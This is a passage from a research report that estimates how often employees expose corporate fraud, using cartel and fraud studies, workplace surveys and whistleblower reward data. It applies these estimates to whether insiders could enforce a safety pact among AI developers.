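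So the figures in the table are upper limits on the yearly chance of discovery, and they can't be used to work out how many cartels escape. Harrington and Wei found that many researchers had missed this, including one of the pair in earlier work. A group of economists had cited the American and European estimates to a US appeals court as evidence that more than two thirds of conspiracies go undetected.

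In Peru, for example, the estimated yearly chance of detection is 61 percent under the first competition law and 17 percent under the second. The cartels caught under the first law were much shorter, and the formula automatically gives a higher detection rate when cartels are shorter, as Galano and García Oré acknowledge. The authority may therefore have been no better at detecting cartels in the earlier period.

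### Catching the same firm twice

Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, used capture-recapture, a method from ecology that doesn't depend on how long cartels last. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist might catch 100, tag them, release them, and later catch another 100. If 20 of the second hundred have tags, each catch took about a fifth of the fish, so the lake holds about 500.

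A firm counts as tagged once it has been caught in a cartel. Suppose the European Commission catches a firm in 1990 and again in 1995. Ormosi assumes the firm was catchable in the years between, so each year the Commission missed it lowers the estimated detection rate. Ormosi also allows for firms that leave the catchable group for good because they stop colluding, close down or learn to hide their collusion better, and estimates that 71 percent of firms leave in the year after the Commission catches them and 12 percent in each later year.

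Ormosi studied 492 firms that the Commission caught between 1984 and 2005, 94 of them more than once. The estimated chance of detection was below 20 percent in all but three years and often below 10 percent. The version published in 2014 extends the data to 588 firms and to 2009, according to Ormosi's note on the data. Galano and García Oré summarise its result as a 10 to 20 percent chance of detection a year.

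Unlike the earlier studies, this one shows how detection changed over time. Detection peaked in 1993 and 1998, around when the US and then the EU introduced leniency programmes, which reward firms for confessing. But the study depends on a small number of repeat offenders. It also assumes that a firm caught twice could have been caught all along, but the firm may have behaved honestly for several years and then joined a new cartel. The study covers only firms that the Commission caught at least once, and those it never caught are probably harder to catch, so this estimate is also an upper limit. Ormosi concludes that authorities discover less than a fifth of all cartels, but the estimates are yearly, so the share that authorities eventually discover could be much higher.

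The economists Davies and Ormosi instead used simulations to estimate the total harm from cartels. On cautious assumptions, they found that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones, so detected cartels account for at most a third of the total. The figure for corporate fraud is also one third, but this is probably a coincidence, because the cartel figure weights cartels by the harm they do.

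None of the cartel studies estimates how often an employee was the first to expose a cartel, so they can't provide a probability of detection by insiders. They do make the Andersen estimate more believable. That estimate is equivalent to 17 percent a year, which is at the upper end of the American and European figures. Those figures are for other offences, were calculated using other methods, and are themselves upper bounds.

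### From one third to 4 percent

Employees were the first to expose 12 percent of the alleged corporate frauds that came to light, and about a third of frauds come to light. The insider detection probability is therefore

0.33 × 0.12 ≈ 0.04

An employee would be the first to expose about one fraud in 25.

The better-known 17 percent also leads to an estimate of 4 percent (0.23 × 0.17). It leaves out the 64 frauds that companies revealed themselves, so the detection probability has to leave them out too, which lowers it from 0.33 to 0.23. Using 0.33 would give 5.6 percent, which would be right only if employees had also prompted about 17 percent of the companies' own disclosures.

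The table shows the result for both shares and for more generous assumptions about secret tips, using the best estimate and each end of its confidence interval.

| Employees' share of exposed frauds | Detection probability 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, as coded | 2.9% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| 17%, if employees also prompted some confessions by companies | 4.1% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| 21%, if employees tipped off journalists in every case credited to them | 5.1% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
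| 35%, if employees also tipped off the SEC and other agencies in every case | 8.4% | 11.6% | 15.8% |

The last two rows are extremes. The 12 percent share comes from 26 of 216 cases, so chance alone could put the true share anywhere from about 8 to 17 percent. Using the class actions' detection probability of 0.47, which matches the 216 frauds more closely, raises the 4 percent to 5.6 percent, while using Zakolyukina's 0.06 lowers it to 0.7 percent.

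Crediting only the first to expose a fraud slightly understates how many frauds employees would expose on their own, because some employees were about to report when a newspaper or someone else exposed the fraud. This seldom happens, since most frauds stay hidden. If each kind of detector exposes frauds at its own steady rate, employees would expose 4.7 percent of frauds if nobody else were looking, compared with the 4.0 percent they are credited with now.

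A company that treats 4 percent as its own risk makes a more important assumption. The figure is an average over all frauds, and it applies to a particular fraud only if hidden frauds resemble exposed ones, which they may well not. Suppose that half of all frauds are known to dozens of employees and the other half to only a handful, and that employees expose 7 percent of the first half and 1 percent of the second. The average is 4 percent, but a company that confines its secret to a handful of people, as the organisers of a hidden project would, faces a risk of 1 percent.

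Several errors bias the 4 percent estimate upward. If the search of Andersen's former clients found only 70 percent of their frauds, the figure falls to 2.8 percent, and it should fall further because all companies faced extra scrutiny after Enron. Other errors bias the estimate downward. Secret tips are potentially the largest source of these, as the table shows. If Andersen's clients were a quarter more fraudulent than other companies, the figure rises to 5 percent. A range of 3 to 8 percent allows for most of these errors, but not for the possibility that the search missed a great many frauds.

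The data are also old. The 216 frauds had all come to light by 2004, years before the SEC began paying whistleblowers. No later study has been able to use an event like Andersen's collapse.

The 4 percent chance that an employee exposes a fraud is also spread over about two years. At a steady rate, that is about 0.2 percent a month, or 2 percent a year. The figure excludes frauds that employees stopped before the public heard of them.

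## Surveys of how many employees see misconduct and report it

In surveys, most employees who have seen misconduct at work say they reported it. Yet employees are the first to expose only about 4 percent of corporate frauds. Both findings can be true because a manager who receives a report may not pass it on.

One of the largest surveys comes from the Ethics and Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US organisation that promotes corporate ethics programmes. ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023) surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries through an online panel between August 2022 and January 2023. In the median country, 65 percent had seen at least one violation of the law or of their organisation's standards in the previous 12 months. Of those, 72 percent had reported it, and 46 percent of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation.

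Out of 1,000 employees, roughly 650 would have seen misconduct in a year, 470 would have reported it and 215 would have felt punished for reporting it. Nearly half of all workers cannot be uncovering serious fraud every year, so most of what they report must be fairly minor. ECI asks about 26 types of misconduct and counts them together, so an employee who saw four types and reported one would apparently count as having reported. Only 12 percent of employees had seen corruption involving a public official.

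The share of employees who see misconduct depends heavily on the survey. The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024) describes a survey by the Institute of Business Ethics and the Compliance Institute of over 12,000 employees in 16 countries. In that survey, 25 percent had been aware of misconduct or illegal activity in the past year, up from 18 percent in 2021. ECI's long list of types of misconduct may explain much of the difference between its results and these, since people remember more when prompted.

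The share who report is also uncertain. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million responses from employees of 98 companies, puts it at half. That is lower than ECI's figure, though one would expect it to be higher, because Ethisphere runs an award for ethical companies and the firms it surveys presumably care about ethics more than most.

All of these figures are self-reported. Nobody checks whether employees who say they reported misconduct really did, or whether they made a formal complaint or an informal remark. Surveys can also miss concerns. Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied a consulting firm where employees filled in a questionnaire and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20 to 41 percent of 44 interviews, depending on what counts as a favourable rating, an employee gave a favourable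 rating and later voiced a substantive concern.

Surveys that ask employees what they would do are weaker evidence still, because people who have never had to decide whether to report misconduct may predict their own behavior poorly. Fair Play Talks reports a US survey by the law firm Outten & Golden in which a third of employees said fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting unethical or illegal conduct. That is close to the 28 percent in ECI's survey who saw misconduct and did not report it.

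ECI's retaliation rate is lower than the rates among well-known whistleblowers, but it is high for complaints that mostly pose no threat to the company. The rate is based on what employees perceived, so it could include bad appraisals they would have received anyway. ECI's earlier research found that retaliation usually starts within three weeks of a report. Reporting has become more common but not safer. In ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), 69 percent of US employees who saw misconduct had reported it, a record at the time, while the share suffering retaliation had risen from 22 percent in 2013 to 44 percent.

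### What companies do with the reports

ECI does not break down who received the reports, though it notes that employees prefer to tell a person they know. Many of these conversations are never recorded, but reports to formal hotlines are. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million hotline reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest hotline provider.

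| Subject of the report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Human resources, such as harassment and discrimination | 54.9% |
| Business integrity, such as bribery, conflicts of interest and falsified records | 15.7% |
| Misuse of company assets | 11.8% |
| Workplace safety | 8.1% |
| Accounting and finance | 0.7% |
| Unclassified | 8.7% |

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires these channels for complaints about accounting, yet fewer than 14,000 of the reports were about accounting, or at most about 14 per company over the whole period. The share of reports about accounting fell after 2010, when Congress introduced rewards for people who report to outside regulators, so some employees may have taken their concerns to the SEC instead. A report of a skipped safety test at an AI developer would probably be classed under business integrity, though the employee might not think to use the hotline.

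Companies that received more internal reports later faced fewer government fines and lawsuits. When hotline use was one standard deviation higher, companies had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements, according to *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Stubben and Welch's summary of an earlier version of the study.

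Stubben and Welch think that the reports let managers fix problems before they grow. That is plausible, but well-run companies may also be better both at encouraging reports and at staying out of court. Stubben and Welch's finding that hotlines were used less at companies with signs of manipulated earnings or weaker corporate governance fits this second explanation. Internal reporting may therefore work worst at the companies most likely to break a safety commitment.

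The earlier version of the study found no sign that heavier hotline use led to more reports to regulators. This would limit what a hotline could achieve in a safety pact, because the other members would never learn of a breach that an internal complaint had prevented. They would have no more reason to trust the developer than before.

Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested whether hotlines work by sending four inquiries about alleged misconduct to each of nearly 250 firms. The inquiries concerned manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. A fifth of the firms had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong web page. About 10 percent did not respond in good time.

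Most firms therefore passed, but the test was easy because Soltes measured only whether an employee could get through and receive an answer, not whether the firm would have stopped the misconduct. Employees at the bank Wells Fargo called its hotline many times to report the fraudulent creation of customer accounts, but according to Soltes, the bank's officers did not follow up.

Anonymity protects employees but can also make their reports easier to ignore. University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes a study of audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts. Committee members found anonymous allegations less credible and often chose not to investigate them, even when they pointed to very serious problems, but committed significant resources to an identical allegation from a named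 person. The neglect was worst when the allegation threatened the directors' own reputations. The top layer of control in the White House Accord is also a board committee, so an AI researcher who wants it to act may have to give their name.

### From an internal report to public exposure

Most people who report misconduct outside their company have tried to report it internally first. Soltes cites SEC figures that 83 percent of people who took allegations to the SEC's whistleblower hotline had already raised them within the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who covered Edward Snowden's leaks from the NSA, describes the same pattern among people who go to the press. They usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, and almost all of them then try an official channel without success.

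Employees who fail to resolve a concern internally may rarely report it outside, even if most people who report outside tried internally first. Suppose 1,000 employees raise concerns internally, five of them later contact a regulator, and one other employee contacts the regulator directly. Then 83 percent of the regulator's informants tried the company first, but only 0.5 percent of the employees who raised concerns internally went on to contact the regulator.

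The available figures for the whole path from seeing misconduct to exposing it look like this:

| Step | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| An employee sees misconduct within a year | 25–65% | Employees in many countries |
| An employee who has seen misconduct reports it to somebody | 50–72% | Employees in many countries |
| The company's hotline has no obstacle to reporting | 80% | Nearly 250 firms |
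| The company responds in good time | about 90% | The same firms |
| An employee is the first to expose the wrongdoing | about 4% | Frauds at large US companies |

These figures can't meaningfully be multiplied together, because they describe different people and different kinds of misconduct. But the size of the drop before the last row is informative. Suppose ten employees know about a typical fraud and decide independently what to do. If each had a 72 percent chance of telling somebody, the chance that all ten kept quiet would be about three in a million. Each would need only a 0.4 percent chance of exposing the fraud for employees to be the first to expose 4 percent of frauds. If fifty employees knew, each would need only a 0.08 percent chance.

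So either employees report serious fraud far less often than ordinary misconduct, or nearly all of their reports never leave the company. Both probably happen. The small number of accounting complaints in the hotline data supports the first explanation, and Wells Fargo is an example of the second. The 72 percent figure should therefore not deter a developer considering a breach unless its managers are willing to act on reports or the employee is willing to go outside the company.

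### What senior people keep to themselves

Most of these surveys ask ordinary employees about the things they see. A decision to hide a training run would involve senior managers and perhaps directors, who may behave differently. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43 percent of board members said that in the past two years they had chosen not to report concerns about misconduct in their organisation, compared with 19 percent of employees.

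This may only mean that directors hear about more misconduct, not that they are less willing to speak up. If 86 percent of directors and 38 percent of employees had had a concern, each group would have stayed silent about half the time. But directors do seem to have reason to be afraid. Four in ten said they had faced retaliation after an issue was reported, or had seen someone else suffer for reporting, compared with 16 percent of employees. Some senior people speak up anyway, as the executives among the corporate fraud whistleblowers did.

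### Surveys of staff at AI companies

AI workers have voiced safety concerns for years. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report for the US government that found significant worries among people at some leading AI companies. It is much less clear how many would act on them.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54 percent said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent mentioned fear of losing shares in the company. An ordinary law against dismissal would not remove either risk.

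The 82 percent includes anyone who kept quiet at least once, even if they later wrote to a manager or spoke up about something more serious. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who doubted a chatbot's accuracy and said nothing would also count. The survey therefore doesn't contradict ECI's finding that most employees who see misconduct report it, and it can't be turned into a probability that an AI researcher would expose a broken commitment.

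Employees also need to know which reporting channels they have and what these cover. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a row over its restrictive non-disclosure agreements. According to Transformer, it was still the only major AI company to have done so in late 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to follow. Transformer criticised OpenAI's policy because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI has since expanded the policy, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, calls the new version the most comprehensive among frontier developers (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), four companies said that their policies protect people who report in good faith without being certain of a violation. Such protection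 matters for staff who see only part of a breach, but this finding relies on the companies' own descriptions of their rules.

Staff may judge a reporting channel more by what happens to their colleagues than by its written rules. Koch (2026) recounts in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after the signing of the White House Accord. One of them had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. According to Koch, OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers dispute. Koch founded AIWI and is not a neutral source, but even if OpenAI was right, other employees could reasonably become more careful about whom they talk to. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that staff at Google DeepMind in London have grown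 frustrated with legally binding limits on what they can say in public.

Some insiders respond by disclosing information outside the company anonymously. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists 30 anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, of which 16 concerned AI safety. By AIWI's count, there were more anonymous cases in that one year than named cases in nearly a decade. Because AIWI selected the 30 cases, they can't be used to estimate how often insiders choose anonymous disclosure over silence.

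A more direct measure may come from a survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns employees could raise, what stops them, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and the survey includes trivial questions about the industry that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI plans to publish a report. People who volunteer for a whistleblowing group's survey probably have more concerns than their colleagues, and perhaps less fear of voicing them, so the answers could overstate both how much misconduct AI staff see and how readily they would report it.

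## Whether firms behave better when employees are likelier to report

When a company decides against fraud because an employee might report it, there is no case to count. Suppose 100 companies are committing fraud and 10 percent of the frauds come to light. A new reward for employees doubles the chance of exposure to 20 percent, and half of the companies stop. Ten frauds still come to light, so the reward appears to have had no effect, even though it halved the amount of fraud. If the reward had deterred no one, 20 frauds would have come to light and it would have appeared to work.

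To detect deterrence, researchers need a measure of wrongdoing that doesn't depend on anyone exposing it, such as warning signs in a company's accounts or the amounts that hospitals bill. They also need a comparison group. No government assigns whistleblower laws to companies at random, so researchers look for natural experiments, events that made reports more likely at some companies than at others for reasons unrelated to the companies' honesty. They then compare how the two groups changed. If a warning score falls from 10 to 7 at the companies where reports became more likely and from 10 to 9 at the rest, the estimated effect is a 2-point drop, the difference between the two declines. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

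### Companies that an employee has accused

The simplest test is whether companies behave better after an employee accuses them. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) compared accused companies with control firms and found that misreporting fell significantly at the accused companies. They also avoided tax less aggressively. The effect lasted at least two years after the year of the allegation.

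The sample consists of 317 listed companies whose employees complained to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration between 2003 and 2010, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. The agency handles whistleblowers' complaints of retaliation by their employers. In Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, Wilde says that managers become more careful after a complaint because they realize regulators may now look at the company more closely.

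The main weakness is that employees don't accuse companies at random. If they tend to complain when misreporting is unusually bad, the accounts would probably improve over the next few years anyway. Control firms solve this problem only if their accounts started out equally bad. The sample also leaves out whistleblowers who suffered no retaliation, or who never filed a complaint about it. The study measures how companies behave after an employee has spoken up, but a safety pact also needs to restrain companies that nobody has accused yet.

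Accusations can be expensive even before a regulator acts. An earlier study, *Whistle Blowing*, found that share prices fell by an average of 2.8 percent, relative to the market, in the five days around an employee's public allegation. The average fall was 7.3 percent when the allegation was that the company had manipulated its earnings. Some of the loss reflects investors learning that the company was less profitable than they had thought, rather than a penalty for cheating.

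### The threat of a rewarded report

A better test of general deterrence is whether companies change their behaviour when reporting becomes more attractive to employees everywhere. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made reporting more attractive by creating the SEC's whistleblower rewards, which are available when a report leads to sanctions of more than $1 million.

Dodd-Frank applied to all listed US companies at almost the same time, which leaves no obvious control group. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, found one by using state False Claims Acts, which reward people who report fraud against the state. Some states already had such acts, and if the pension fund of one of these states owned shares in a company, an employee who reported accounting fraud there could already claim a reward. Dodd-Frank therefore changed less for these companies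 than for those without such an investor, where the threat of a rewarded report was new.

Companies newly exposed to the threat of whistleblowing improved more. Their F-scores, which use a company's accounts to estimate the risk that it is manipulating them, fell by up to 22 percent, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*. Berger and Lee suggest that managers tightened internal controls to find and correct fraud before a whistleblower reported it.

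In an earlier thesis, Lee tested the state laws themselves. States adopted them at different times between 1987 and 2010, so a single national event, such as a recession, is unlikely to explain the results. Companies that became exposed to one of these laws through a pension fund were 7 percent less likely to commit accounting fraud than companies that were not exposed.

If 100 companies would otherwise have committed fraud, a 7 percent fall means 93 still do, and a 22 percent fall means 78 still do. These are worthwhile effects for a law that costs companies little unless they cheat. But these rewards left most of the fraud in place, and a pact among a handful of AI developers might need to deter every one of them.

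The estimates could be too high or too low. An F-score measures how suspicious the accounts look, so a company could lower its score by making honest but more cautious accounting estimates, or by hiding its fraud better. Pension funds also don't choose their investments at random, and the rest of Dodd-Frank may have affected the two groups differently. But the comparison companies faced the new federal reward too, and if it also made them more honest, the difference between the groups understates the law's total effect.

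CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) describes a second study of the same programme that used a different warning sign, accruals. These are the part of reported profit that a company hasn't yet received in cash, such as unpaid invoices, and an unusually high level can mean that managers are inflating profits. The post also describes earlier work on companies that lobbied over the proposed programme. Their internal compliance systems were significantly weaker than other companies' and put less emphasis on employee reports. Investors seem to have welcomed the programme, because US shares rose relative to Canadian and global benchmarks around the main steps towards introducing it.

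### Cheaper and better-paid reporting

The accounting studies show that companies changed after the law did, but they don't show whether employees reported more. Two other natural experiments provide some of the missing evidence.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in US unemployment benefits. Higher benefits reduce what employees lose if they are fired for complaining, so the increases lowered the cost of reporting (*K* in the model of the employee's decision) without changing anything else about the complaint. Employees then filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, which found more violations and imposed more penalties.

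The rise in violations suggests that the extra complaints had substance, not that workplaces became more dangerous. It can't show deterrence, because a count of violations that inspectors find has the same defect as a count of exposed frauds. The study does show that the fear of losing a job keeps real problems hidden.

The effect was concentrated in firms with poor employee relations, weak internal controls and little monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. Stubben and Welch found the opposite pattern for internal hotlines, which employees used less at companies with weaker governance. An outside regulator combined with some financial security for employees may therefore help at firms where internal reporting fails. But unemployment benefits wouldn't do much for an AI engineer with $3 million in shares at stake, so a similar policy for AI companies would have to protect the shares.

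Larger rewards had a similar effect. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses as a natural experiment a series of appeals-court decisions that increased the financial incentive to bring qui tam suits. After these decisions, whistleblowers filed more suits, and the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger share of them. The government would probably have joined a smaller share if the extra money had attracted mostly worthless claims, so the findings offer some reassurance to theorists who worry about false reports. However, the longer investigations also cost the government more.

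### Money recovered and fraud deterred

Qui tam suits over Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, provide the largest estimate of deterrence. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, estimated that successful suits with $1.9 billion in settlements also deterred nearly $19 billion in Medicare spending. That is about ten times the money recovered, which is the usual measure of such suits.

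The estimate comes from four case studies of extra payments to hospitals for unusually expensive patients, the drug Botox, a spinal procedure called kyphoplasty, and unnecessary hospital admissions. In each case, Leder-Luis compared the suspect spending after the whistleblower sued with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other medical spending chosen to track the suspect spending before the suit. Any later gap between the two is an estimate of the spending that the suit prevented.

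The result depends on whether the mixture matches what spending would have been without the suit. Leder-Luis let the mixture draw on spending from other periods as well as on other treatments. Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025) objects that this extra choice gives the researcher more freedom to find a good fit, but accepts the conclusion because the gains are so large compared with the costs. A bigger limitation is that all four suits succeeded. Suits that fail or concern small frauds presumably deter less, so the ten-to-one ratio doesn't apply to qui tam suits in general. Health care is also an industry where employees expose an unusually large share of fraud.

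Still, the study shows that counting only recoveries is misleading. In the four Medicare cases, counting only settlements would have missed about nine tenths of the benefit. *Prioritizing Prevention* (Leder-Luis, 2026) argues that governments make this mistake when they calculate whether anti-fraud work gives value for money.

A newer comparison is much less favourable to lawsuits. *Fighting Health Care Fraud* (Leder-Luis, 2026) examined "ambulance taxis", companies that charged Medicare for taking dialysis patients to routine treatment by ambulance. The data cover all dialysis patients' claims from 2003 to 2017. The government tried three remedies in different places at different times.

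| Remedy | Scale | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Civil suits | 26 cases in 18 federal districts | None found |
| Criminal prosecutions | 43 cases in 16 federal districts | About 20% reduction |
| Medicare pays only after a physician confirms that the ambulance is necessary | Introduced state by state | 68% drop in payments |

The drop under the last remedy lasted. The drop was in payments rather than fraud, so it could include some rides that patients needed. But requiring approval in advance worked far better than threatening punishment afterwards.

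It is unclear why civil suits worked for Botox and hospital admissions but not for ambulances. The ceiling on penalties discussed earlier might explain this difference. A large hospital chain or drug company can pay a heavy settlement and has a reputation to protect, while a small ambulance company may have few assets and can close. Leading AI developers are more like the large hospital chains and drug companies.

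### The first leak from a Liechtenstein bank

Every bank that helps customers hide money has many employees who could expose those customers. For years, customers seem to have thought this was unlikely. In February 2008, the public learned of files on customers of LGT Bank in Liechtenstein that a former employee, Heinrich Kieber, had sold to the German authorities.

Johannesen and Stolper (2021), in *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, found that depositors suddenly withdrew money from tax havens in general, not just from Liechtenstein. Investors also marked down other banks. In a working paper, Johannesen and Stolper reported that Swiss banks with known links to tax evasion lost 2.2 percent of their market value in the first four days. The banks most involved in evasion lost the most.

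The financial crisis was already under way, but the banks most involved in evasion did worst, which a general fall in bank shares would not explain. EU Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits* reports that other media events about tax evasion did not cause similar falls in share prices, which suggests that investors were reacting to a higher risk of exposure rather than to bad publicity.

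Some depositors who withdrew money from the tax haven may have declared it, but others could have bought property or hidden the money somewhere else. The study is therefore good evidence that one leak frightened people, but weaker evidence that it led them to pay the tax they owed.

Later leaks had similar but smaller effects, as one would expect if the first leak changed people's beliefs about the risk of leaks. For example, a depositor might think there is a 90 percent chance that the risk of a leak is 0.1 percent a year and a 10 percent chance that it is 5 percent. The depositor's overall estimate would then be about 0.6 percent a year. A leak within a year should raise that estimate to about 4.3 percent, but a second leak the next year would raise it only to 5.0 percent.

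Executives at AI companies might react the same way to a first public case at one developer. The depositors feared tax authorities, who could use the files against them, so the effect on executives would depend on what happened to that developer.

### Cartels and the race to confess

Cartels are the closest match to a safety pact in that they are agreements among rivals that no court will enforce. But the cartel agreement is itself the crime, so authorities want to break it up, whereas they would want a safety pact to last. The useful lesson from cartels is about secret wrongdoing that several parties share.

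Competition authorities try to break up cartels through leniency programmes, which reduce or waive punishment for the first member firm to confess. These programmes do not reward employees for reporting their firm. An employee may well have told the firm's lawyers about the cartel, but the firm decides whether to approach the authorities.

Suppose two companies run a cartel that the authorities could never discover by themselves, and each would be fined $100 million if the other confessed first. Without leniency for the first to confess, neither has any reason to do so. With leniency, a company that sees a 10 percent chance of its partner confessing faces an expected fine of $10 million for staying silent, and doubling the fine doubles that figure. In an experiment summarised by Competition Policy International, high fines strongly deterred cartels when the first to report received immunity,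 even with no chance of detection by outsiders. Participants seemed to be deterred mainly by distrust of one another. Without leniency, the chance of detection mattered more.

#### Do leniency programmes deter cartels?

In 1993 the US Department of Justice made leniency automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) used all federal cartel charges over 20 years to infer what happened to undiscovered cartels.

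Suppose, for illustration, that 20 cartels form each year, and each cartel has a 10 percent chance a year of being discovered and another 10 percent chance of collapsing on its own. The number of cartels settles at 100, and the authorities discover ten a year. If leniency doubles the chance of discovery, discoveries first rise to 20, then fall as the number of cartels shrinks, settling at about 13, still above the original ten. If leniency also halves the number of cartels that form, discoveries settle at about seven.

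A jump in discoveries followed by a fall below the starting level is therefore a sign of deterrence, and Miller found that pattern. The test has no comparison group, since the reform applied to the whole country at once. It also works only if the chance of discovery stays high. If the surviving cartels learned to hide better, or if prosecutors became too busy with confessions to look for other cartels, discoveries would fall even if the reform deterred no one.

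Later work is divided. The economist Steffen Brenner found no evidence that the European Union's first leniency programme, introduced in 1996, made collusion harder. That programme was less generous than the American one, and his data end soon after the EU revised it in 2002, so the study provides little evidence about the current rules. Leslie Marx, Claudio Mezzetti and Robert Marshall estimate that 80 to 90 percent of US leniency applications arrived after the Department of Justice had already opened an investigation. If so, most confessions help prosecutors prove a case they have already begun rather than reveal a cartel nobody suspected.

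If leniency makes weak cartels fall apart, those discovered soon after it begins should be the more durable ones. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found that international cartels broken up immediately after leniency began had lasted longer than those uncovered later. This fits deterrence, but it could also mean that leniency exposed a backlog of old cartels.

*Cartel destabilization and leniency programs* avoids the problem of studying only detected cartels by measuring how intensely companies compete in different industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It finds that leniency programmes increased competition. Countries may adopt leniency alongside other reforms that increase competition, so the study uses an instrumental variable, something that influences whether a country has a leniency programme but is assumed not to affect competition in any other way. The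 result is reliable only if that assumption holds.

These studies make it more likely than not that the American programme deterred some cartels, but they don't show how many, or that every leniency programme works. Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang point out that most theoretical work in favour of leniency assumes that authorities will keep putting the same effort into finding cartels by other means. If authorities reduce that effort, leniency could even increase the number of cartels.

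#### What a safety pact could copy

Leniency would be easy to apply if two AI developers secretly agreed to mislead the same auditor, since each could expose the other. But in most breaches that a pact has to prevent, a developer acts alone. For example, a developer that carries out a prohibited training run hides it from its rivals, so none of them can confess to it.

The developer may still have to race its own employees to report a breach. Suppose the penalty is $500 million, or $50 million if the company confesses before anybody reports it. If there is a 20 percent chance that an employee will report, keeping quiet costs the company $100 million on average, so confessing is cheaper. If the chance is only 4 percent, keeping quiet costs $20 million on average and is the cheaper choice. Lenient treatment can therefore strengthen the threat from employees, but only if they are likely enough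 to report.

### Reward programmes today

The United States now rewards individuals, as well as companies, for exposing cartels. The Department of Justice and the US Postal Service announced the programme for individuals on 8 July 2025. A report qualifies only if the crime also harmed the Postal Service's property or revenue, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Department of Justice Antitrust Division Announces Whistleblower Rewards Program*.

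The programme made its first award, of $1 million, on 29 January 2026. The award was about 30 percent of the $3.28 million criminal fine that EBLOCK, an online auction platform for used vehicles, agreed to pay over allegations that it had failed to stop bid-rigging and fake bids (National Law Review, *DOJ’s Antitrust Division Makes First-Ever Whistleblower Award*, 2026).

Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) notes that an Antitrust Division official spoke of a "frenzy" of new reports in the programme's first eight months. One would expect an early rush when a new reward is introduced, because there are already cartels to report. It will take years to find out whether fewer cartels now form.

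The SEC's programme is much larger and older. The figures below for the first three years come from Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, and those for the latest year come from Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. Each fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Individual awards | Average award |
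|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The averages are misleading because a few people receive most of the money. In fiscal 2026, three awards made by August came to $77 million, almost half of the year's total. By then, 14 other whistleblowers had received less than $500,000 each. A senior AI researcher who expects less than $500,000 would have little financial reason to risk a career.

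There are far more tips than awards. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips that year, including about 12,000 from two people. The law firm Phillips & Cohen puts the previous year's total at about 24,980, of which the same two people sent over 14,000. Without their tips, the number rose from fewer than 11,000 to about 15,000, an increase of more than a third, while the published totals rose by only 8 percent. Only 11 percent of the tips in 2025 concerned companies' disclosures and finances, the category closest to corporate fraud. More than half concerned market manipulation or fraudulent securities offerings.

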